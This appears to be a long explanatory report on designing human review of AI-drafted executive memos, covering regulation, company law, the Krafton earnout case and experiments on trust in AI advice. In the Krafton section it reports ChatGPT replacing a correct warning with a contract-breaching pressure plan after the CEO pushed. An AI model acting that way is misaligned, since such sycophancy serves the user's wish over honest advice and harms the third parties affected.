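Even the best review arrangement fails if the reviewer lacks the means to do the job. The consultancy BCG's *When a Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that asking employees to review AI output can create a false sense of security. Reviewers need expertise that matches the material. In BCG's example, nobody would want an accountant to review their medical test results. The supplier memo needs a reviewer who understands supply contracts, and someone else may have to judge the 18% figure.

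Time is the requirement that companies most easily undermine. BCG, which sells advice on these projects, points out that careful review reduces the efficiency gains that justified the AI system, so employees who fear slowing things down may only skim. If the system saves an analyst six hours on a memo and a proper review takes two, the real saving is four hours. A business case that counts all six leaves no time for the review.

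The reviewer also needs access to the contracts, the calculation, the record of options the system dropped, and the executive's original question. This access is best arranged in advance, because a reviewer who has to request each document from the plan's sponsor will probably request fewer.

Independence means that the person who wants the plan has no control over the reviewer's pay, promotion or workload. If choosing the cheaper supplier would let the head of purchasing meet a savings target, a member of the purchasing team can provide useful facts but would be a poor final reviewer. A small company with no suitable reviewer could ask an outside accountant or a non-executive director to review the few decisions that could ruin it.

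Finally, the reviewer needs the power to stop the action. An objection need only hold the action until someone senior to the plan's sponsor decides, giving written reasons if they overrule the reviewer. Few companies would give a risk analyst a permanent veto. If the sponsor is the chief executive, the objection has to go to the chair or a committee of the board. The hold should also work in practice, because the reviewer can only give an opinion if the purchasing software will send the termination notice anyway.

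### How often companies require approval

Most companies with a formal AI policy say they require some human approval, but they differ widely on how much. Zapier surveyed 518 directors, vice presidents and top executives in July 2026. Gillespie reports that 26% said people approve every AI action that is feasible to review, and 29% said people approve most of them. Another 30% said they reserve human intervention for high-stakes actions, and 15% said they have no human approval.

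Zapier sells a feature that pauses automated work for approval, so it benefits if executives worry about unsupervised AI. It surveyed only companies with an AI policy and at least 100 employees, and approval is probably less common among companies without a policy. The questions also covered AI actions of every kind, such as updating customer records, so an executive's answers are weak evidence of how the company handles a draft for its board.

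Gillespie claims that companies that approve every feasible action don't get better output than those that intervene only when the stakes are high, but gives no measure of output quality for either group. In workplaces where unsupervised AI had already caused problems, 49% of executives thought there was too much oversight of AI, compared with 9% elsewhere. Gillespie suggests that overloaded reviewers were approving work without checking it, or that companies that watch closely notice more failures. It is also possible that the companies tightened their rules after something went wrong and executives now find them tiresome.

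G2's *Bounded Autonomy* gives higher figures for sensitive work, where 77% allowed AI only to assist, with mandatory human approval, and 71% relied on human review as their main safeguard. Yet 42% let agents run core workflows unsupervised. Both can be true if companies don't regard their core workflows as sensitive. G2 runs a software review website and presents the figures as advice to software sellers, urging them to advertise human oversight as a product feature.

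Employees also don't always follow written rules. In a separate survey of 548 American executives at companies with 500 or more employees, Zapier found that nearly four in five believed their staff were bypassing governance processes to get AI workflows running faster. Zapier recommends building the rules into the software. It sells such software, but the recommendation is still reasonable because a software block is harder to ignore than a policy document.

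Reviewers can't block a recommendation that an executive gets directly from a chatbot. Deloitte found in a 2026 survey that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions. Much of this use is probably private, so it never produces a draft for a reviewer.

### Fortis Advisors v. Krafton

One such private consultation ended in court. Will (2026) decided the case, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in October 2021 for $500 million. It also promised the sellers an earnout, a further payment based on the business's performance after the sale. Krafton owed $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million in the studio's best year, up to a limit of $250 million, so revenue of about $150 million would earn the full amount.

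The contract left control of the studio, including launch dates, with its founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and with Ted Gill, who later became its chief executive. Krafton could dismiss them only for narrow causes such as intentional dishonesty.

In May 2025, Krafton's finance team projected that launching the game *Subnautica 2* in August would lead to an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Krafton valued the studio at about $93.5 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had personally led the purchase of the studio and feared looking like a "pushover".

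On June 2, Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that the company would very likely still owe the earnout if it dismissed the three men for cause. She also saw a "lawsuit and reputation risk". *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, by Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, credits this warning to Krafton's legal team. Kim had brought the legal department into the discussions by then, but the message Will quotes came from Park.

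Kim turned to ChatGPT, which also answered that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". According to the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder's *How a Chatbot Broke Up a Corporate Marriage*, the chatbot produced a strategy only after Kim pressed further. At its suggestion, he set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. ChatGPT also drafted a plan in case no deal was possible. It advised Krafton to present the dispute publicly as a matter of quality and fans' trust, lock down the publishing rights and access to the game's code, prepare its legal defence, and combine hard and soft pressure on the studio.

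Krafton followed most of the plan over the next month. Its legal department prepared a letter, sent on June 10, demanding that the founders return to leading the game's development. On June 12, Krafton posted a message on the studio's websites falsely stating that the founders were considering an invitation to return. It also locked the studio out of its account on Steam, the main online shop for the studio's PC games, so the studio couldn't launch the game. When talks stalled on June 27, Krafton's head of strategy wrote to Kim that a takeover might be easier, and Kim replied, "Set a date."

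Krafton dismissed all three men on July 1, giving their plan to release the game too early as the only reason. In court it dropped that reason and argued instead that the founders had secretly given up their roles and that all three men had downloaded company data. Will rejected both arguments on March 16, 2026. Will found that Krafton had long known about the changed roles, and that downloading the data was wrong but not dishonest, because the men did it to protect the studio's work.

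Will reinstated Gill with control over the launch and ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam. She did not return the founders to their posts. She extended the earnout period to September 15, 2026, adding the 258 days between Gill's dismissal and the ruling, and left damages for later.

The court never decided that question. *Subnautica 2* came out in May 2026, and the parties settled on July 1. Zwiezen (2026) reports in *The Big Subnautica 2 Legal Drama Has Finally Been Settled* that all current employees of the studio will receive bonuses in three annual instalments. Gill said the developers would get "significantly more" than the original agreement provided, according to The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses* (2026). 문 (2026) notes in *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* that Krafton disclosed the settlement but not its terms.

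According to the full headline in The Next Web, the "CEO who used ChatGPT" stepped down. That description fits Kim, but the article makes clear that Gill left.

Most of the fault was Kim's, because he decided to go ahead despite having correct information. He had Park's warning and the chatbot's own first answer, and Park also sent him the contract's clause on control of the studio. ChatGPT did produce a plan whose central step, taking control of publishing, broke the contract. This resembles the sycophancy described earlier, since the chatbot replaced a correct but unwelcome answer with a plan that served the user's wish. It is unclear how much Kim had to push, because he deleted some of the relevant conversations, including the one with the first answer.

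The more useful lesson for a company designing its review is that Park had no authority to stop the plan. She was right about both the earnout and the lawsuit, and she spoke up a month before the dismissals, but Kim could carry on anyway. Another employee told a colleague that people seemed to be looking for excuses not to pay, and that didn't stop Kim either. The legal department, which might have challenged the plan, helped to carry it out. Will's opinion describes no vote on the plan by Krafton's own board. A rule that sends any such plan to the board, with the written objections attached, might have stopped it, though the same $191.8 million gave the directors a reason to agree with Kim.

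The case is weaker support for a legal duty to review AI advice. Gioino (2026), in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying*, reports that Will expects executives to use independent human judgement instead of leaving decisions to an AI system. That statement does not appear in the opinion, which is based on the contract. Dhanawade and colleagues note that the ruling sets no new legal standard for using AI, but they warn that a court may treat chatbot conversations as evidence, as Will did.

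### Who takes the blame

Kim had the power to decide, and the judge held his company responsible. A more junior reviewer may instead be blamed for an outcome they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

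The objection applies to many review arrangements. The reviewer typically didn't choose the model, can't see how it was trained and has no say over how many drafts arrive in a day. If a bad recommendation gets through, the company can blame the reviewer who approved it. In Zapier's survey, 38% of executives whose companies had suffered from unreviewed AI work said the company had disciplined an employee or team or held them accountable. Gillespie doesn't report whether those people could have prevented the problem.

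People usually argue that somebody has to answer for a decision. BCG advises companies to hold users accountable rather than AI systems, to rule out the excuse "AI made me do it". An LLM can't lose its job or pay damages, and if no person answers for the result, nobody has much reason to read the draft carefully. This argument is convincing for the approver, who is free to say no, but less so for a reviewer who has ten minutes and no access to the contract.

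A company can address much of the objection by matching each person's responsibility to what they control, in writing, before anything goes wrong. The approver is responsible for the decision, and the executive who introduced the system is responsible for its data feeds and known faults. The reviewer is responsible only for a stated list of checks. For the supplier memo, that would include reading the notice period in the contract, but not checking the new supplier's finances if the reviewer asked for the accounts and never received them. The reviewer should also be free to return a draft marked "not reviewed" when there isn't enough time, and the approver should then have to treat it as unchecked.

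## What control standards, regulators and company law require

Companies can mostly divide these responsibilities as they like. No general law in the United States or the European Union requires a person to review an AI-drafted memo before a chief executive acts on it. The most closely related rules cover banks, AI systems that assess individuals, and directors who rely on other people's advice. The most complete guidance on the review itself is voluntary.

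### COSO's guidance on internal control

COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, published its guidance *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* in February 2026. COSO is a private American body funded by five accounting, auditing and finance associations. It is best known for its 2013 framework for internal control, meaning the checks a company builds into its work so that its operations and reports are reliable and it obeys the law. Managers of companies listed in the United States generally have to assess their controls over financial reporting every year against a recognised framework, and most choose COSO's, which gives the 2013 framework some legal weight. The new guidance is only advice, though an auditor may well ask whether a company follows it.

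An executive risk memo falls within the guidance, which covers operations and compliance as well as financial reporting. COSO sorts AI systems by what they do, because product names change too quickly. It lists eight capability types:

- extracting data from documents
- cleaning and combining data
- processing transactions and reconciling accounts
- coordinating multi-step tasks as an agent
- judgement, forecasting and insight generation
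- monitoring for anomalies
- retrieving and summarising knowledge
- human–AI collaboration, such as working with a chatbot

The system behind the supplier memo probably uses at least three of them, since it extracts contract terms, retrieves passages and makes a forecast. Separating them helps a reviewer find where an error began. In one of COSO's examples, a legal team uses an AI tool to find the clauses in supplier contracts that allow termination without cause. The tool works well on clean files and badly on scanned faxes, so the team routes doubtful scans to a person and has reviewers confirm each clause before anyone relies on it for a legal decision. A manufacturer about to end a contract should check its clauses the same way, however accurate the forecast is.

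The memo as a whole best fits the type "judgement, forecasting and insight generation", for which COSO recommends a qualified reviewer for every material output and written thresholds that determine who must sign off. The memo should cite its sources and state the model version and known limitations. Reviewers should vary the key assumptions to see how much the result changes. The company should also test the forecasting method on past periods and compare it with a challenger model, a second model that estimates the same thing differently. If reviewers disagree, the company should record the dissent as well as the final verdict.

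These are sensible controls, but the suggested measures are weaker. One is the mean absolute percentage error, the average gap between forecast and outcome as a percentage of the outcome. It works for monthly sales or cash flow but not for the memo's €9 million expected loss, because the actual loss will be either €50 million or nothing. A €50 million loss gives an error of 82%, and a loss of zero makes the formula divide by zero. The company could instead check whether about 18 in 100 suppliers with an 18% estimated chance of failure do fail, but a manufacturer with forty suppliers would wait many years for a useful answer.

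Another measure is the percentage of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off, but a company can reach 100% without anyone reading a draft. COSO also suggests sampling outputs to measure how often the system invents facts. This is more informative, but it doesn't show how many of the system's errors the reviewer catches.

When an executive asks a chatbot for a plan, that use falls under COSO's category of human–AI collaboration. For this category, COSO recommends acceptable-use rules, training, input filters, logs of prompts and outputs, and verification before anything enters an official record. Its suggested metrics are the share of sessions with citations, the number of blocked prompts, data leaks and completed training. None of these would detect automation bias, which COSO names as a key risk in this category.

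The guidance leaves the amount of human checking open. COSO describes a range from full re-performance, where a person repeats the system's task, to risk-based sampling of exceptions. The choice should depend on how much damage an error could do, how quickly the damage could spread and how hard the error is to detect. For the supplier memo, full re-performance would mean recalculating the chance of failure, the loss and the switching costs from the original records. That could take as long as writing the memo without AI, but the company makes such a decision perhaps once in several years.

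Sampling suits the packaging orders better. But if the system selects the exceptions, the reviewer never sees errors in outputs the system scored as high-confidence, so the sample should also include some ordinary items.

For financial reporting, COSO adds a test of whether managers rely on the AI system. If the system matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves them using only its output, the manager is relying on it. The company must then meet the usual standard of evidence for financial controls, including a record of the prompt, settings and model version. If a person repeats the matching on all items or a sample and documents the work, COSO treats managers as not relying on the system and accepts proportionately less evidence. That seems generous for small samples, because a person who checks 20 of 1,000 matches still depends on the system for the other 980.

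Most risk memos don't directly affect financial reporting. The test becomes relevant when someone reuses a figure from the memo in the accounts, for instance to write down an advance payment to a supplier that may fail.

### Bank supervision in the United States

US bank supervisors developed the most useful standard for the reviewer long before LLMs. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the statistical models that banks use for lending and risk. Its central idea was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7 defines as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes.

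Effective challenge of a model depended on the challengers' competence, incentives and influence. They needed the technical knowledge to criticise the model. Their incentives were stronger when they were separate from the developers, and when pay and company culture rewarded criticism. Their influence came from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior management.

These conditions closely match the expertise, independence and power to stop an action that reviewers need in any company. Krafton's head of corporate development, for example, had too little influence to stop the plan.

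On April 17, 2026 the supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Effective challenge generally carries over, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). But the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the guidance as Bulletin 2026-13.

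The guidance isn't enforceable either, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. KPMG points out that supervisors can still act if managing models poorly leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A bank therefore can't safely stop checking its models, but an examiner would have to object to the consequences rather than the missing procedure.

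Under the exclusion, some parts of a typical risk memo can be in scope and others out. The OCC defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. If a bank wrote the supplier memo, a statistical model that produced the 18% would be in scope. Multiplying 18% by €50 million would be out of scope because it is simple arithmetic, and so would the LLM that turned the result into a recommendation. If the LLM made up the 18%, the whole memo would be out of scope, although the figure would need more checking. A bank would do better to apply effective challenge to the whole memo.

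In April the agencies also promised to ask the industry "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not seem to have done so by early December 2026. On November 4, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the OCC's own framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI, following an executive order, so the framework also covers ordinary chatbots.

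Risk management is one of the activities the framework lists, so an examination of a national bank can cover an executive risk memo. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that a bank may set the level of human involvement according to the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, how easily the bank can reverse an action, and the number of cases. These factors resemble the questions for sorting recommendations by stakes. The framework creates no new requirements or expectations for banks, but it shows them what an examiner may ask about.

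A bank should classify a drafting system by its most important use, in line with the OCC (2026) framework's principle that controls could increase with the potential consequences. One of the framework's examples could mislead a bank on this point. The OCC writes that a simple agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model "limited to internal drafting assistance". This is true of most drafts, but a draft that persuades the board to drop a €30 million insurance policy can do more harm than an agent that pays small invoices.

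Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group of the state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that federal regulators have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

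Some officials doubt that human-in-the-loop review is the right requirement. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more. That view makes sense for an agent that handles thousands of payments, but it is less convincing for a system that produces a few executive memos a month.

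None of this binds a manufacturer. A manufacturer's bank might ask about AI controls before making a loan, but that would be the bank's own commercial condition, not a supervisory requirement.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight directly, and in more detail than the American rules. It applies to high-risk AI systems. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that the people who oversee it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

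- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The Act mentions automation bias, particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for decisions by people. Executives use risk memos for this purpose. But Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, and the provider doesn't have to show that overseers resist it.

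A separate article requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support. These requirements are close to the American conditions for effective challenge, but the Act makes them a legal duty.

Most executive risk memos fall outside these rules because the Act defines high risk by a system's purpose, not by the money involved. Apart from systems in regulated products, a system is high-risk if its intended use is on a list that includes recruitment, the management of workers and access to essential services. Choosing a supplier isn't on the list, so the supplier memo is not high-risk even though the manufacturer could lose €50 million.

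An AI system is more likely to count as high-risk when its memos assess individual people. Recommending that a plant cut forty jobs for lack of orders would probably not make a system high-risk, but a system meant to use performance data to recommend which forty employees to lay off very likely would be. The list of high-risk systems includes those that banks use to assess the creditworthiness of individuals, but not of companies. It also includes systems for risk assessment and pricing in individuals' life and health insurance.

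The Act exempts some systems on its list that perform a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. The exemption never applies if the system profiles individuals, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate things like their performance or reliability. A system that ranks employees would normally profile them and so would not qualify, even if the company argued that it only prepares a decision for an executive to make.

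A company that uses a general chatbot for such purposes can also take on the provider's duties, including the design duties in Article 14, if it changes the system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A human resources department could make such a change without buying or building anything new.

These duties are not yet in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July 2026 amendment, gives December 2, 2027 as the new starting date for the systems on the list, replacing August 2, 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the requirements will cover systems on the market before the new date only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, with a separate 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities. The modification rule may matter for LLM-based products because their developers often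 replace the underlying model. A buyer should ask the supplier whether it would treat such a replacement as a substantial modification.

One duty does apply to the supplier memo now. Cuatrecasas explains that the amended Act requires providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate them, taking into account the staff's knowledge and the context of use, but does not require any particular level of literacy. A short course for reviewers on the faults of LLMs would be a reasonable way to meet this duty, and probably more useful than a general video for all staff.

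### Directors' duties in Delaware and Australia

Company law focuses more on the people who make decisions than on the AI system. Delaware's law governs the internal affairs of most large American companies. Under section 141(e) of its General Corporation Law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information and reports from its officers, employees or board committees. The same protection applies when they rely on anyone else the company selected with reasonable care, on matters they reasonably believe are within that person's professional or expert competence.

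Delaware's courts do not appear to have decided whether software can count as such a source. The wording suggests that it can't count as an expert, because the law refers to a "person" with professional or expert competence. A director would have only a weak argument that a stored AI memo is one of the company's records, because that reading would let a company turn any text into protected advice by saving it.

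It is safer for an officer to review the AI-generated memo and present it to the board under their own name. The directors then rely on the officer, and the law clearly covers that reliance. But if the directors know that the officer only forwarded the memo, a court could doubt that they relied on the officer's judgement in good faith.

The best-known warning is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*. In 1980, the directors of Trans Union approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting. They relied largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had seen neither the merger agreement nor a valuation study. In 1985, the Delaware Supreme Court held that section 141(e) did not protect them, because a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". A board that approves an AI-drafted plan from a one-page summary, without asking where the figures came from, could face the same objection.

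Section 141(e) protects only directors. The chief executive or finance chief who ends the supplier contract as an officer has no matching protection in the statute. The gap is odd for AI advice because officers will receive far more of it than directors will.

Directors also have a duty of oversight, often called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a reporting and control system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim to proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell. According to the complaint, the board had no system for monitoring food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people. A 2023 decision about McDonald's confirmed that officers have an oversight duty too, generally within their own areas.

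The duty is unlikely to cover a badly chosen supplier. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on American mortgages, the Court of Chancery declined to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk. Shareholders have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that a decision was careless. Directors are more likely to be liable when the AI system helps the company obey the law, for example if a food company's board learns that the system keeps missing safety alerts and does nothing.

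Delaware also allows companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many do. The law therefore gives directors good reason to set up a review process and respond to its warnings, but only a limited financial reason to make the review thorough.

Australia is stricter than Delaware about when directors may rely on advice. Section 189 of its Corporations Act treats a director's reliance on employees, professional advisers, other directors or committees as reasonable unless someone proves otherwise. This presumption applies only if the director acts in good faith and independently assesses the advice, taking into account their knowledge of the company and the complexity of its business. Delaware's statute does not explicitly require an independent assessment.

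The Federal Court applied a similar standard to the directors of the shopping-centre group Centro in 2011. They had approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors argued that they had relied on management and the auditors, who had missed the error. Justice John Middleton found that the directors knew enough about the debts to notice the error, and that they could not delegate reading and understanding the accounts.

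The case was about annual accounts, for which directors have a specific legal responsibility, so it doesn't require them to check every figure in every risk memo. But an Australian director can use someone else's review only to inform their own assessment, not to replace it, and would be unwise to rely on an AI summary that conflicts with something they already know.

### What the file should contain

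None of these rules prescribes a file for the supplier memo, but a single file can hold the answers to most of the questions an auditor, examiner or judge would ask. The contents below combine COSO's recommendations with the conditions for effective challenge and for directors' reliance.

| What to keep | For the supplier memo | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the first draft | The executive's question, the unedited memo, the date, the model version and its settings | What the system produced, and whether the question invited the answer |
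| The evidence | The contract, the delivery records, the data behind the 18%, and a list of documents that nobody could obtain | What the reviewer could and couldn't check |
| The reviewer | Name, relevant experience, reporting line and time available | Competence and independence |
| The checks | Clauses read, calculations repeated, assumptions varied, and the result of each check | That someone examined the content |
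| Objections and changes | Each objection, the answer to it, any remaining dissent, and the edits between the first and final versions | Influence, and good-faith consideration |
| The decision | The approver's name, the reasons, the date and any conditions | Who decided, and on what basis |
| The outcome | A date for comparing the estimates with what happened | Whether the estimates were any good |

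The checks are the most important part. A general statement that someone reviewed the work proves little. For example, the OCC discloses that it prepared its framework for examiners with the help of AI, and adds that the document was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". That is better than no disclosure, but a reader can't tell who the person was, what they checked or whether they changed anything important. For the supplier memo, "I read the termination clause and recalculated the expected loss" is much better evidence than "reviewed and approved".

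Reviewers should write their notes before the decision, because even honest reviewers remember their doubts differently once they know the outcome. The software can save the prompt, model version and edits automatically, so reviewers need to record only their checks and objections.

The file should be smaller when less is at stake. COSO describes the aim as "traceability, not paperwork". For a €15,000 packaging order, the automatic log and an occasional sample are enough. Reviewers who have to fill in a long form for every order will probably start copying the answers from the last one.

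A written objection with a reasoned answer is usually a better defence in a lawsuit than a file without objections, which can look as if nobody examined the plan. Deleting awkward records, as Krafton's chief executive did with some of his chatbot conversations, tends to look even worse. Written objections might still help the other side, particularly if the company ignored them without giving a reason. If the reviewer needs legal advice on the plan, the company should ask its lawyers early how to keep that advice confidential, since copying a lawyer into a chatbot conversation is unlikely to do so.

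## How readily managers accept wrong AI advice

A complete file proves that somebody examined a draft, but not that they would have noticed a wrong answer. People accepted wrong AI advice less than 10% of the time in some experiments and about 80% of the time in another. Most of the difference probably comes from who took part, whether they could check the advice, and whether they had their own answer before seeing it. Only a few of the experiments used managers.

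### Executives forecasting a share price

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 executives and managers saw a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then randomly split them into two halves. One half could consult ChatGPT but not talk to each other, while the other half discussed the share in small groups without AI. Everyone then made a second forecast.

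Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that the ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while the discussion group lowered its forecasts by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts turned out to be less accurate than its first, and the discussion group's turned out to be more accurate. The ChatGPT group also gave more forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treat as a sign of overconfidence, while the discussion group gave fewer.

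The result on accuracy is limited evidence because all the forecasts were for the same share in the same month, so the researchers had only one outcome to compare them with. A group that raises its forecasts will look worse if the price ends up low, but in a month when Nvidia soared, ChatGPT might well have looked like the better adviser. The decimals are ambiguous too, since some executives may have copied a figure from the chatbot's answer.

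The rise in optimism is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how the share price later moved. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT extrapolated the past rise, that its detailed answers impressed the executives, and that people in a group avoid bold forecasts for fear of looking naive. Chen and colleagues support the first explanation, since they found that LLM forecasts of share returns were too optimistic and relied too heavily on recent trends. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data, and a current model that can search the news might have been more cautious.

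The researchers recommend using AI for a first assessment and then discussing it with colleagues. This is sensible, but no group in the experiment did both, so it is unknown whether discussion would have undone the optimism or spread it.

### Consultants and a case chosen to mislead GPT-4

In a 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave about half of 758 junior consultants at BCG a case designed so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would get it wrong on a first attempt. The case described a fictional company with separate brands for men, women and children, whose chief executive wanted to invest in one of them. The consultants had to say which one, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders.

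Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which consultants had to choose the right brand using figures and interview notes. GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed a clue in the notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those also given a short course on using it. On average, the GPT-4 users were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, the difference suggests that using GPT-4 caused between 14 and 25 of every 100 consultants to miss an answer they would otherwise have got right.

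Warnings and financial incentives did not stop consultants from accepting GPT-4's wrong advice. According to BCG, the 30-minute course included an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and a caution against relying on it for such tasks. The consultants who took the course still did worst, perhaps because it made them overconfident. Success in the experiment counted towards their annual bonuses, and BCG named the top 20% to their managers. Even the consultants who had done best on an earlier test without AI performed 17% worse with GPT-4. Many participants told BCG that they had found its reasons very convincing.

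The experiment shows how people respond to a wrong answer but doesn't measure how often AI gives one. GPT-4 is more than three years old, and current models would probably find the clue in a case like this. Most consultants who used GPT-4 still chose the right brand. On a different task, inventing and marketing a product, consultants did much better with GPT-4 than without it, and those who changed its draft the most tended to make it worse.

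The participants had at most about four years of work experience on average, so they resemble the analysts who might review a memo more than the finance chief who approves it. But the mistake could easily occur in a risk memo. Suppose the delivery records support the 18% chance that the supplier fails, but a buyer's notes from a recent visit mention that the supplier has just found a new investor. A reviewer who checks only the numbers will find nothing wrong.

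### Later experiments with managers

Most of the more recent experiments with managers did not include advice that the researchers knew to be wrong. They are more informative about how AI affects managers' confidence and thinking.

*Beyond Black Boxes* describes an experiment in which 976 managers learned the same method for developing a strategy, then worked on a strategic problem alone, with GPT-4o, or with a purpose-built system of three AI assistants. Both kinds of AI made the managers more confident and more optimistic about their strategies. Experts also rated the strategies developed with GPT-4o modestly higher on average, so some of those managers' extra confidence was justified.

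The purpose-built system improved the work of experienced managers without inflating their confidence. Highly educated managers, such as those with PhDs, became more confident without producing better strategies. Differences between subgroups often fail to replicate, so a company shouldn't exclude reviewers with doctorates because of this result, but it also shouldn't assume that intelligence makes a reviewer reliable.

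Time limits create a different problem. Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, tested 348 people on a strategy task. Those who used an LLM considered more aspects of the problem but in less depth. They also suffered more from information overload and were no better at foreseeing what would happen. An executive with half an hour to review a draft listing twenty risk factors could easily have the same experience.

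Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, gave 150 senior executives a written scenario about investing in research and development. The executives trusted advice from an AI system more than advice from a person, and they rated the decision's quality higher when the advice came from AI. This was partly because they thought the AI system made the process more structured. However, an LLM can produce a tidy table of scores for a bad plan as easily as for a good one. The study predates ChatGPT, and because the investment was hypothetical, it can't show whether the executives were wrong to trust the advice.

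A field experiment at a large European savings bank had a more favourable result. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared investment advice from an AI system alone with advice on which a human banker had the final say. It tested whether the bankers would spoil good advice by overriding it, and found that giving them the final say did not lower the quality. This is reassuring about algorithm aversion, but it is little evidence of whether the bankers could catch mistakes, because a banker who approved everything unread would also have left the quality unchanged.

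Executives may also consult a personal chatbot alongside the company's system. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts over 32 rounds. In some rounds they gave their own forecast, saw one from a company AI and one from a personal AI, and then gave a final answer. In that answer, they gave an average weight of 0.35 to their own forecast, 0.37 to the company AI's and 0.28 to the personal AI's. With those weights, someone who first estimated a loss of €40 million, then saw estimates of €50 million from the company's system and €60 million from a chatbot, would settle on about €49 million.

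The two AI systems together therefore had nearly twice the influence of the person. Whether that is too much depends on how good the AI forecasts are. The larger risk is that an executive treats the chatbot as an independent second opinion. The experiments on strategic advice showed that LLMs from different companies can favor the same options, so two that agree may both be making the same mistake.

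### Attitude, effort and pay

The experiments with managers rarely show which kinds of errors people miss. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. In a task that resembles part of a reviewer's job, each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that the AI had supposedly read from the table, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

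The participants caught 82% of the errors in which the figure had a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. In another table, the AI's figure was correct, but seeing this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it. People without the necessary knowledge therefore both missed real errors and rejected a correct figure.

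In the supplier memo, a €50 million loss copied as €5 million would be like a wrong digit, while a loss estimate that leaves out penalties the company would owe its own customers is more like a breach of the rules. The result suggests that a reviewer who catches several typing errors may still miss the errors that matter.

Beck and colleagues asked 1,230 of the participants for their views on AI and automation a week or more before the task. Those with a less favourable view caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more of the correct figures. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

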